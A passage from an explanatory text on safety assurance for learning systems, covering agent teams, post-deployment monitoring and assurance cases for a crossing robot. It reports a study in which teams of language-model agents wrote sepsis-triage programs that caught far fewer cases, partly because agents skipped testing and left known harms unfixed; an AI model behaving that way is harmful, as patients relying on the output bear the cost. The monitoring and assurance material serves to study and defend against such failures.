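The attack requires access to the agents' policies and the state of the whole system. An outsider may not have this access, but the team's own engineers do, so they can use such attacks to find a system's weaknesses before anyone else does.

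### Teams of language-model agents

Testing each agent alone is not enough when the agents are language models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases conflicted with a limit on cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five tested, at 3 points, so neither a single-agent test nor a team test on another task predicts how a team will behave. Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in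 teams less likely to test the finished program and to fix the harm they found. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help, but a written safety specification combined with one agent in charge of safety usually did. All five models were from Anthropic, though *The Collaboration Gap* found a related problem in models from many developers, most of which solved mazes worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

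### Monitoring after deployment

Peers mostly change after testing ends, so someone has to keep checking. The attack on the robot hand shows that monitoring should cover safety cost directly. The paper describing the attack suggests comparing the cost that the agents predict with the cost that actually occurs, and raising an alarm if cost rises while reward stays normal. The monitor should preferably have its own sensors, because false readings that mislead the agents could otherwise mislead it too.

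Monitoring can also check the assumptions behind a guarantee, such as the peer's top speed and the number of machines nearby. An adaptive system's detectors can use the same records. It also helps to count how often a filter overrides the robot, since a sudden rise probably means the robot is meeting situations it did not meet in training.

Imrie and colleagues recommend logging erroneous behaviour and the sequence of events before each failure. In their example, engineers could trace a crash to the decision that led to it, then add a shield to override that decision. *Physical AI* adds that claims about rare events need a record of how many times the event could have happened, because two near misses in 50 crossings are alarming but two in 50,000 may not be.

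The count of clean runs should restart whenever a peer changes. Suppose the robot has completed 3,000 runs with one peer and 50 with its replacement, all without a collision. The bound is about 0.1% for the old peer but 5.8% for the replacement, and pooling all the runs would hide the difference.

### Putting the evidence together

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Imrie and colleagues' method, AMLAS-RL, builds such a case for a reinforcement learning system in six stages: setting the scope, refining the safety requirements, planning training and tests, training, verification and deployment. A separate team does the verification, and the developers don't see that team's plan beforehand, so they can't tune the system to pass. If a stage fails, the engineers return to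 an earlier one.

A case for the crossing robot could combine proof, tests and monitoring. Suppose it uses its cautious policy, which waits for an empty route.

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The collision risk is at most 1% per run, whatever the peer does | Model check with a free peer | More than ten crossings per run |
| The robot stalls on at most 1 crossing in 1,000 | 3,000 test crossings without a stall | A stall, or a change of floor |
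| There is one peer, and it never exceeds the assumed speed | Speed tests and 300 monitored runs | A faster or additional machine |
| The robot runs the policy that was checked | A comparison of the software files | Any update |

The model check limits the collision risk to about 1% for peers in $B$. If the 300 monitored runs are independent and all involve a peer in $B$, they show that at most about 1% of runs involve a peer outside $B$. The total risk is therefore at most about 2%. The evidence on stalls and the evidence on peers each have 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

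Two kinds of evidence support each other less when one is derived from the other. Imrie and colleagues also checked a simplified model of their vehicle with PRISM. The check gave a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal and a 5.8% chance of a collision, close to the results of the random tests. But they had estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 random trials of the same vehicle. The agreement therefore suggests that the simplified model is adequate, but adds little independent evidence that the vehicle is safe.

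A reviewer should also compare every formula with the requirement stated in words. The paper swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so its first formula literally requires a collision probability of at least 60%, although the reported results fit the intended meaning.

The vehicle in this example has no peers, so a case for a team needs additional entries for the peer assumption. Past runs can't provide all the evidence for these entries, because the 300 monitored runs give no evidence about a faster machine that the operator buys next month. The case therefore also needs a rule that nobody may add, replace or update a machine until an engineer has checked whether it belongs to $B$.

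Such a rule is hard to enforce when the peers belong to someone else. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government on language-model agents, warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls cover. Two companies that share a warehouse, for example, can agree to announce updates in advance, but if one forgets, the other has only its monitoring and its cautious policy to rely on.
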